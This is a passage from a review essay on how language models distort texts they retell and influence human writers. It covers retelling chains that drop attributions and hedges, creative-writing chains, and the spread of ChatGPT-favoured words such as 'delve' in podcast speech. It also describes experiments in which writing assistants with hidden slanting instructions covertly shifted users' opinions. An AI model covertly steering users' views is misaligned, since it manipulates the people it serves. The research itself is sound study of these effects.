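so each chain removes a share $1-s$ of the distance, and Perez and colleagues call that share the attractor's strength. With invented numbers, take positivity on a scale from −1 to 1, an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. The attractor lies at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends its first chain at 0.1 and its second at 0.34.

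A straight line can have only one such resting point, but with two of the language models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family, the texts gathered around two different levels of positivity. For these models, the formula gives a single position that may lie between the two groups, where few texts end up.

The experiment ran five chains for each combination of six language models, 20 original texts and three tasks, or 1,800 chains in all. The task greatly affected the strength of the attractors, which were weakest when models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, stronger when they were told to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they were told to continue it. Toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) had stronger attractors than positivity, reading difficulty or length, and quickly fell to almost nothing. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice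 of words more random, strengthened the attractors in the two more constrained tasks. This agrees with *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025). In that study, distortion built up over repeated translations, but a lower temperature and a more restrictive instruction reduced it.

Perez and colleagues also found that the first step often poorly predicts the result after fifty, especially in the two looser tasks. When told to take inspiration from a text, the language model Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps its texts were more toxic. Summarising is a tighter task, which may be why ChatGPT made most of its changes in a single step. Even a chain that has settled may change again. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary run in which a story stayed in much the same region from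 about the 14th step to the 41st and then left it.

### A news article after a hundred retellings

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what happens in retelling to an argument or to the person who made it, which scores for positivity or length do not show. The paper reports five studies, with 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps, received the text and an instruction to share its important parts with "the next AI agent". A final instruction asked for a version for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed original and retold texts to about 200 people per study.

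The first study used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The table compares the article with the retold version that readers saw.

| | Original article | After 100 retellings and the version for people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and council vote | $4.7 million, approved 6–3 | The same |
| The objection | Councilman Robert Tran argues that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to grow | The project has "a high probability of schedule delays"; Tran is gone |
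| The figure of 40% | How far a parks project in 2019 went over budget | How far this project may go over budget |
| The case in favour | Library director Susan Park speaks of a turning point for public education and expects 35 new jobs | Gone |
| Start of work | January | January 2024 |
| Public opinion | 62% for, 27% against, 11% undecided | 62% for |

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 items of information in the article. On average, 8.8 were left after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain and the council's name in half of them. Dates, the vote count and people's names survived moderately well. Quotations, most percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared quickly. After one step, half of the chains had lost the hedges and the claims people made. Few texts pass through a hundred language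 models in practice, but one or two summaries would be enough to cause this kind of loss.

The paper describes the process as compression without substitution, meaning that the language model deleted details and did not replace them. The printed example only partly supports this. The retelling adds the year 2024, which is not in the original, and moves the 40% from one project to another. A count of surviving items could easily miss the second error because the figure is still there.

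Omitting Tran removes a reason to doubt the prediction. In the original, Tran, a politician who voted against the plan, predicts that it will cost too much, so a reader can discount the prediction. The retold version presents the overrun as a risk that the project faces. The framing of the project as a likely overspend survives, and it gains authority because its source is missing.

People also damage provenance when they retell things, though in a different way. In *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020), participants passed on rumours, for example about a serial killer in town. A participant who heard from a friend that "a friend told me" would usually credit the rumour to "a friend", dropping one link. This makes the source seem close however far the rumour has travelled. It also makes the rumour more plausible. In the first study, people rated a rumour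 more plausible when it came from a friend with a relevant connection, such as a father who was a policeman on the case, than when it came from just "a friend" (4.11 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale). A replication found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance, but the rumour credited to the policeman's child was still rated more plausible when the two studies were combined.

In one of the retelling experiments, participants had to say how they knew, so it shows how people alter a source when pressed for one, but not how often they leave it out. Nobody asked Gemini how it knew. Still, a listener who hears about the policeman's son can ask the teller for the source, while a reader of the retold library article has nobody to ask.

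The readers' test suggests that when a retelling drops a speaker's name, readers can credit the statement to the wrong person. Just 1% of those who read the retold article correctly identified who had called the timeline unrealistic. The paper lists three possible answers: Tran, Park and the mayor, Elena Vasquez. Only Vasquez appears in the retold text, so most readers probably attributed the objection to her, although she intended to sign the measure.

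Readers of the original answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, while readers of the retold version answered 42%. Almost all of the difference came from the two questions about the new jobs and the councilman, whose answers were missing from the retold version. Its readers scored 78% and 88% on the two facts that remained, the cost and the level of public support, so poor memory was not the cause. They rated the information as less sufficient, but their support for the renovation did not change detectably.

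### Certainty and competing arguments

In the second study, retelling made cautious texts more assertive and overconfident ones less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. The texts' scores on a ten-point scale of assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4 and the range had shrunk by 87.5%, which is the kind of convergence an attractor would produce.

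The texts converged in their level of confidence but not in their content. One hedged original called any link between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical" and mentioned that preferences might shift elsewhere. Its retold version says "recent research" finds sweeteners less effective than many hope, because people eat more later in the day. The original mentioned neither the research nor the later meals. One of the confident originals, which called weight loss beyond question, became a single bland sentence about people using sweeteners to manage their weight.

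Readers found the retold versions more credible and were more willing to share them. The hedged text's credibility rating rose from 3.78 out of seven before retelling to 4.42 after it, and the confident text's rose from 3.42 to 4.31. The paper's finding that retold texts seem more credible comes from these texts about sweeteners, whereas its finding that facts are lost comes from material about libraries. The original sweetener texts were also odd. Hardly any human author would write that it is "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and a reader might well trust almost any plainer version more. The result shows that readers trust a moderate tone even when the retelling has added unsupported claims, but not that language models make ordinary journalism more credible.

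In the third study, a balanced text about personal data presented three points of view, each as something that some people think. On average, fewer than one of the three remained by the end, as measured by a count of keywords. The texts increasingly turned the disagreement into a list of factors to weigh. The version that readers saw lists three numbered trade-offs, such as "Utility vs. Security", and doesn't attribute a view to anyone. The texts advocated little, so the balanced account had not become propaganda for one side, but readers could no longer learn from it that people disagree, or who those people are. Readers' agreement that the text presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale.

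The fourth study put competing framings in the same text. One text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and another gave four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text had two strong arguments, which raised considerations that come to mind easily and seem relevant, and two weak ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara based this division on earlier research with people and checked it with another language model. They then counted how many of each argument's key terms were left after 100 steps.

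When the arguments were retold together, the strong ones kept 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%. When each argument was retold alone, strength made little difference. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its terms alone but only 14% when retold with the others, while the free speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% with the others. On average, retelling the arguments together lowered retention by 15 percentage points for the weak ones and three for the strong ones, but with only eight arguments that difference was not statistically reliable. Arguments for and against the proposals were preserved equally well overall, so the chains showed no general political slant.

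This resembles content bias, except that an argument's chances of surviving depended on what else was in the text. A single number for its appeal, like the $s$ of the earlier mathematical model, cannot capture that. The queue framing of the road charge might survive summarizing when it appears alone but disappear when the text also mentions the cost to commuters.

Key terms are also a crude measure of an argument, because they can survive when the reasoning is lost. The retold text about the speaker that readers saw describes "a four-pillar framework" and names all four considerations, including the weak ones, but gives no reason for any of them. Readers' agreement that the text presented both sides fairly dropped from 6.46 for the original to 4.46 for the retold version. Readers of the retold version were also less confident of their own position, but they supported the invitation about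 as much as readers of the original did.

### A pull towards the negative, or muted emotion?

The last study seems to contradict the 2023 experiment, in which ChatGPT retained bad news. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, at five levels of emotional intensity. All five became calmer as Gemini retold them, and the two most emotional fell by more than three points on a seven-point scale.

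The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara had a language model rate the tone. A summary can keep the man with the cold but describe him without emotion. The retold library article, for example, has a flat tone, yet it keeps the delays and overruns and drops the new jobs and the "turning point". This is one printed example, and the study did not test for a preference for bad news, but it is what we would expect from the 2023 results.

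Breithaupt and colleagues offer further support, because they used the same generation of ChatGPT as Acerbi and Stubbersfield. Human judges rated the emotion of the stories before and after three retellings, and the ratings stayed very stable whether people or ChatGPT retold the stories. So ChatGPT-3 could favour negative events in one experiment without making stories sadder in another. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, chains of three people also preserved how surprising a story was, even when they changed its facts.

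Some emotions also survived better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five further posts about the same move, each dominated by a different emotion. After 100 steps, a language model judge still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry. Joy survived in 89%, hope in 32% and disgust in 4%. Most of the disgusted posts had become hopeful. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, so even a faintly angry post would count as angry. This helps explain how survival rates could be high even though the posts generally became calmer.

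Disgust nearly disappeared, whereas people prefer disgusting urban legends and remember the disgusting parts of stories. These findings are not directly comparable, because the post expressed disgust at a former employer's morals and contained no disgusting event. A fair comparison would need to give Gemini the same urban legends.

Instructions explain another part of the conflict. When the final instruction asked for a version for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27% in one step, and the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. The language model and the texts were the same, and only the intended audience had changed. Most of the posts that lost their anxiety became hopeful, perhaps because training had rewarded encouraging answers to people.

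The main instruction, to inform "the next AI agent", had side effects. After 100 rounds, the calmest post had become a third-person note about a "user" relocating to the Seattle area. The author's last day at the old job had turned into a starting date, and the user was now looking for housing near a light rail line. Some of the muted emotion may reflect the style of such notes. Readers rated the retold posts much less genuine than the originals. Other instructions can distort results in the opposite direction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling language models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make its content look more stable than it otherwise would.

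The choice of language model affects how positive the retold texts become. Perez and colleagues gave six language models the same texts and tasks, and Llama3-8B's texts settled at a less positive level than those of four others. Training is a weaker explanation. They also compared versions of two language models from before and after training to follow instructions, and saw no clear shift in positivity. All of these models are much older than Gemini 3.0 Flash, and later training may have had more effect.

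The two findings are compatible because language models can select alarming facts and report them in a calm voice. This combination could favour a framing that plays on a threat, since the threat survives and the text around it sounds measured. Having both language models summarise the same stories under the same instructions, and scoring the summaries for events as well as tone, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from Gemini and how much from its instructions.

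### One person in a chain of language models

Real chains usually include people. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested how much difference one person makes at different points in a chain. Their chains produced short stories in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. In the rest, a person took one role and GPT-4 Turbo took the others. The experiment had 333 writers, and 227 other people rated the stories.

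Raters found stories from all-GPT-4 Turbo chains more creative than stories from all-human chains, scoring them 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale. But the GPT-4 Turbo stories were much more alike. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories that different chains wrote from the same prompt, and found 0.53 for people and 0.19 for the language model. Two of the GPT-4 Turbo chains, for example, independently came up with a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

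A single human role recovered some of the diversity, depending on its place:

- When people wrote the plan, the final stories had a diversity of 0.36.
- When they wrote the draft from the language model's plan, it was 0.28.
- When they reviewed the drafts, it was 0.21, which was no reliable improvement on the language model alone.
- When they made the revisions, it was 0.40.

Human revisers intervened twice and had the advantage of going last, so no later step could smooth out their changes. Their stories had the lowest average creativity of the four groups, although the differences were not statistically reliable. The comparison between human plans and human drafts is more informative about transmission. First drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft. GPT-4 Turbo then revised the stories twice, and those with human drafts lost about twice as much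 diversity as those with human plans.

A likely reason is that people and language models revise differently. In the all-AI chains, paraphrases made up 44% of the changes that Li and colleagues coded, and most of the plot stayed the same. People more often dropped or transformed parts of the story. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) found a similar difference when people and language models took turns writing a story. The preceding text accounted for 30% of the information in a person's turn and 53% of that in a language model's. People's turns also had more influence on what came next. This may be due more to who followed them than to their quality, since a language model tends to build on whatever it receives.

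If a plan works like a framing, the person who supplies it has a lasting influence even when language models write every sentence afterwards. Conversely, people who wrote in their own words from the language model's plan ended up with stories more similar to one another. Someone who asks a chatbot how to think about a road charge and then writes a letter to the newspaper unaided is in a similar position, though the effect may well be different for an opinion than for a plot.

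## Writing assistants and forgotten sources

Many people who write with a language model never ask it for an opinion. It simply suggests how to finish their sentences as they write an email or a post. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed that such suggestions can change what people think about a public issue as well as what they write.

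The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, request another or keep typing.

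A separate panel of 500 people then judged the sentences. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence praised social media, and the critical one did the same for criticism. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since those who wrote fastest shifted the most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts shifted too, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

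Their survey answers also changed. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant. In both groups with an assistant, opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the posts shifted by about half of one. The larger shift in the posts matters for the spread of a framing because other people see only the posts.

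The experiment had two weaknesses. It covered one fairly mild topic, and Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant might already have affected how participants remembered those opinions.

### Other issues, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Those who received suggestions ended up more favourable to the tests than those who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list and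 then wrote without help. Their opinions shifted less, so new information cannot be the whole explanation.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant used GPT-4. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

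Few participants noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 experiment, 30% noticed an imbalance when the suggestions opposed their own view, but only 10% did when the suggestions supported it.

Warning participants that the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or immediately afterwards. This is more surprising than the weak effect of AI labels in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues, because these participants were told that the text was slanted, not just who wrote it. The warnings may have failed because a warning helps people discount someone else's message, and these participants thought they were writing their own opinions.

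In the first experiment, the opinions of the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words also shifted. This finding is less secure than the main result, because people who ignore suggestions may differ from other people in many ways. It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation Williams-Ceci suspects, which is that people's opinions followed what they had written, perhaps because they inferred their views from their own sentences or wanted the two to match. That seems to require that the suggestions somehow influenced what people wrote.

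### From recalling ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest how an assistant's opinions get into people's writing. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session and pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed the topics in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

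People usually start an opinion piece by searching their memory. Some interviewees thought of friends they had made online during the pandemic, or of friendships that had ended over politics. The assistant's suggestions cut this search short because they appeared when people paused to think. Participants read the grey text and considered whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than finding a point of their own.

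Participants accepted suggested sentences they would never have thought of, as long as nothing in them seemed wrong. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because those were real problems. After accepting a suggestion, people made it their own by changing words or adding examples from their lives, but these edits mostly left the framing unchanged. One participant said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

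Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Some people who rejected a suggestion also wrote reactively, because they went on to argue against it and so wrote about the assistant's topic. Participants said they felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested.

Suppose the commuter uses such an assistant to write to the council about the road charge. The commuter types "I think the charge is", and the assistant suggests "fair, because drivers already pay in lost time". The commuter agrees, changes "fair" to "probably fair" and adds a complaint about spending forty minutes on the ring road every morning. The complaint is true and personal, but it now supports a framing that came from the assistant.

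The session records fit this account. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts, and participants wrote about half of that text themselves. Across all topics, participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it in their own words. The 65% figure may exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the language model continued whatever the writer had started. Someone who already meant to discuss addiction would have received more suggestions about it.

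The comparison between groups is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups also seem to have covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, much as stories written from a language model's plans resembled one another. So a person can reject all of an assistant's wording and still write about the topics it suggested.

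### Why people lose track of where an idea came from

A chain of language models can delete an attribution from a text, as happened with the councilman in the library article. When a person adopts a writing assistant's suggestion, the text often has no attribution to begin with, and the writer's memory is the only record of where the suggestion came from.

Source monitoring is the psychological term for working out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account, in which people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, such as what they saw and heard, when and where it happened, how they felt, and traces of the mental work involved. For example, people remember a friend's face and voice along with a remark the friend made at lunch, and they remember some of the thinking behind an idea they worked out alone.

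People usually make this judgement quickly and without noticing. They can also reason their way to an answer, for example by remembering the armchair in which they read a novel, as *Memory of Fictional Information* describes. If they were busy when they first came across the idea, they may have stored too few details for either method to work.

People find it especially hard to remember which of two sources an idea came from when the sources are similar, because the memories have few features that tell them apart. They then rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. An assistant's suggestion can resemble the writer's own work because it concerns the same topic, appears at the writer's cursor and may complete a sentence the writer began. It is also fluent, and people tend to mistake fluency for a sign that they produced something themselves.

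Unconscious plagiarism occurs when people claim an idea they met elsewhere as their own without realising it, and reworking the idea makes this more likely. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead had participants imagine some ideas from an earlier session, improve others and listen to others again. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, by Perfect and Stark, reports that people later claim ideas they have improved far more often than ideas they have only imagined or heard again. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a further experiment in which people made this mistake even when researchers had them explicitly consider where each idea came from.

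The usual explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, so the two leave similar memories. Perfect and Stark tested a rival explanation, that improved ideas feel more personally relevant, and rejected it. In reactive writing, people improve ideas this way when they adapt a suggestion to their own experience. Adding the forty minutes on the ring road strengthens the commuter's letter, but it also makes it harder for the commuter to remember later that the argument came from the assistant.

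### A test after one week

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people forget which ideas and wording came from a chatbot. The 184 participants, from the UK and the US, worked on eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans or dividing up the work on a group essay. For each problem, they listed five ideas, each in one to three keywords, and later wrote a sentence about each idea.

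Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. All four combinations occurred, so participants sometimes had the chatbot write a sentence for their own idea or wrote their own sentence for the chatbot's idea. When the task called for the chatbot, participants had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting parts. When the task called for their own work, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

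About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
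|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

The second row matters most for the spread of framings because it covers people who put a language model's idea into their own words. These participants correctly identified the idea's origin only 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. In the other 62% of cases, they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own.

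Since there were only two possible answers, the errors also show that participants relied partly on who had written a sentence to judge whose idea it expressed. When they had written the sentence themselves, they credited the chatbot with 8% of their own ideas and 38% of the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written it, they credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas and 79% of the chatbot's. Who wrote the sentence affected their answers almost as much as the idea's true origin did.

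The test may have encouraged this by showing participants the sentences but not the original keywords. They could easily have reasoned that if a sentence was theirs, its idea was too. People outside the laboratory have similar evidence when they reread an old letter or repeat an argument in their own words.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised an item remembered where its idea came from 39% of the time and where its wording came from 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the chatbot with the wording.

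Participants' confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for chatbot ideas they had put into their own words, and it was about the same whether they were right or wrong. An honest person asked to declare any help from AI could therefore leave out the most important part without doubting their answer.

The exact percentages probably do not apply to everyday writing. Few people produce 40 ideas in one sitting while switching between their own work and a chatbot's, which must make the memories harder to separate. Many of the ideas, such as promoting eco-friendly materials, were also ordinary enough that either a person or a chatbot might have had them. The researchers chose problems that would not stir strong feelings, so people might more easily remember the source of a framing that surprised or annoyed them. On the other hand, many arguments circulate for much longer than a week, which gives people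 more time to forget where they came from.

Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that the commuter who never mentioned the chatbot may have left it out because they believed the idea was their own, not to protect their reputation. In that case, a disclosure rule would not have helped.

### What readers conclude about the writer

Readers of the commuter's letter will attribute its framing to the commuter, and may also form an opinion of the commuter from its style. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how AI help changes that opinion. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK gave their views on political proposals, each as a rating, a few bullet points and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of the three. Unlike the assistants in the earlier experiments,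 these models had no instructions to favour a side.

Writers could edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. About half of the time, they said they preferred it because it expressed their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, and it made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. It also made readers think the writers were better educated and richer. These changes were smaller but persisted when the language model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found that language models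 changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

In that paper, heavy use of language models also led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question set, which seems to point the other way. The difference may lie in what people gave the model. In Röttger and colleagues' study, it always received some statement of the writer's position, which it could then express more firmly. A model answering a question without such a statement may avoid taking sides. If so, the same tool could make people with a position sound more certain and leave undecided people without one.

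Writers did not want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect changed neither how often they edited the AI text nor how often they preferred it. Röttger and colleagues then had the language model write several versions and automatically chose the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own position. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but it also made the paragraphs seem less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that competes for users would have little reason to use this method.

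These changed impressions could help a framing spread. Readers may consider a writer worth copying if the writer seems educated and confident, so a language model's fluency can give its user prestige. In a follow-up game, readers entrusted writers with about 1.6 pence more, out of 20, when their paragraphs were AI-written rather than human-written. In another, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did.

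Both advantages appeared mainly in pairs of paragraphs where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself drives the effects. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so these may simply have been pairs of good and bad writing. A fairer test would vary how confident or educated a writer seems while keeping the quality of the argument the same.

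Nobody has yet followed a suggested framing beyond this first reader. Jakesch and colleagues' participants wrote for a discussion page that did not exist, and Röttger and colleagues' readers rated what they read but did not retell it to anyone. A transmission chain experiment could test whether the framing spreads further. The first person in each chain would write with a slanted assistant, and later members would retell the argument from memory. In matching chains, the first person would write alone. The researchers would need to record the suggestions as they appeared, because first writers asked a week later would often sincerely but mistakenly claim the ideas as their own. People also cannot reliably report single words they have picked up from ChatGPT without noticing, so researchers look for those words in recordings of speech.

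## ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

A research paper full of "delve" may show only that its authors pasted in text from ChatGPT, but people chatting on a podcast choose their own words. Hiromu Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out, he noticed himself using "delve" more. He and his colleagues then looked for the same change in other people. The first version of their study, in 2024, covered academic talks, which speakers often read from a script. The July 2026 version adds hundreds of thousands of unscripted conversations and an experiment.

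### Which words ChatGPT favours

The team first needed a list of ChatGPT's favourite words that didn't depend on anyone's impressions. They took about 18,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had three OpenAI language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) polish them, improve them or rephrase them for clarity. For each word they then compared the share of abstracts that contained it before editing, $p_{\text{human}}$, with the share that contained it afterwards, $p_{\text{GPT}}$. A word's GPT score is the difference between the two on a logarithmic scale of odds:

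$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A score of zero means that editing left the word as common as before. If a word appeared in 1 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 52 of the 1,000 edited versions, its score would be about 4, a 55-fold rise in the odds. Nobody knows how often people use each language model or which instructions they give it, so the team calculated the score under 1,000 random mixtures of models and instructions and took the median. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" all scored above 2.5, so editing multiplied their odds at least twelvefold.

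ChatGPT's preference for certain words probably came from training on human ratings. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) suggested this explanation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that the models' design and training text do not explain the overuse, and that a later study of a Llama model linked it more directly to human feedback.

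### Finding unscripted speech

The researchers collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept an episode only if a ten-minute slice from its middle had at least two speakers who took turns at least four times. This removed lectures and audiobooks but could leave in scripted conversations, so three people who did not know the study's purpose rated how spontaneous clips from 399 episodes sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and fillers such as "um". The team trained a classifier on these ratings, applied it to the remaining episodes and ended up with 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

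The researchers also transcribed every episode with the same software. This mattered because YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020, which probably reflects a change in YouTube's software rather than in how people talk. They used another language model to check what each word meant in context, so that Taylor Swift and the Swift programming language did not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

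### What would have happened without ChatGPT

A word can become more common for many reasons, so comparing its frequency before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not isolate ChatGPT's effect. The team therefore used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. Economists use this method to estimate, for example, how much Californians would have smoked without the state's tobacco programme. They compare California with a weighted average of other states that followed the same trend in smoking until the programme began.

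Here other words play the part of the other states. For "delve", the team excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since people might now say "delve" in place of one of those. They also excluded words that ChatGPT notably favours or avoids. From what remained they took the 100 words whose use had changed most like that of "delve" over the previous six years, and chose weights $w_j$ so that the average tracked "delve" as closely as possible up to the release:

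$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $y_{j,t}$ is the (logarithmic) frequency of word $j$ in month $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the estimate for "delve". The words "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars" make up 82% of this average. Their meanings are unrelated to "delve", but their frequencies had a similar history. After ChatGPT's release, the weights stay fixed, and any gap that opens between "delve" and the average is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

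The estimate is too low if ChatGPT also made the comparison words more common, and too high if people replaced some of them with ChatGPT's favourite words. The team chose comparison words to make both effects unlikely but could not rule them out.

The table gives the gap for "delve" in different kinds of podcast, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
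|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The rise in "delve" is clear in science and technology podcasts, likely in business and education, and absent in sports. This is roughly the order one would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of ChatGPT's text. Use in science and technology podcasts rose by a factor of about 1.5 with or without the ten shows that used the word most, so those shows did not produce the rise.

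To see whether this was more than a peculiarity of one word, the researchers took the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, the top 1%, and fitted a line to each word's gap that could bend at the release date:

$$\text{gap}_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{post}}\,\max(0,\; t-T)$$

$T$ is the release date, and $\beta_{\text{post}}$ measures how much faster the word's use grew relative to its control's after that date. It was positive for 28 of the 36 words, and the statistical evidence was strong for 13 of them individually. On average, the words gained about 7% a year on their controls. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not show a corresponding decline.

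### Placebo tests

A word will always differ somewhat from its synthetic control, so the team ran the same analysis on each of the 100 comparison words, which ChatGPT should not have affected. After the release, "delve" departed from its control more than any of these words did, relative to how well each control had fitted before. This gives a p-value of 1 in 101, or about 0.010, the smallest possible with 100 placebos. Under four variations of the method, the p-value ranged from 0.010 to 0.091. The highest value came from a version with only ten comparison words, where 0.091 is the lowest possible.

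The researchers also shuffled the GPT scores among the words 1,000 times, and the words that received the top scores almost never gained as much as the real top-scoring words had. Finally, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. None produced as large an acceleration ($p = 0.034$, again the lowest value possible). This last test is weaker than it sounds because the dates are a month apart and each covers the following 18 months, so the 28 tests share much of the same data.

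Some of the other words are also weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than "delve". "Innovative", "groundbreaking" and "surpassed" are among the words with the clearest gains, but guests on technology podcasts had good reason to use them in 2023 when discussing AI. The team argues that ChatGPT's favourites have no obvious connection with AI as a subject, which is more plausible for "delve", "boast" and "meticulous".

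### An experiment with mugs and cups

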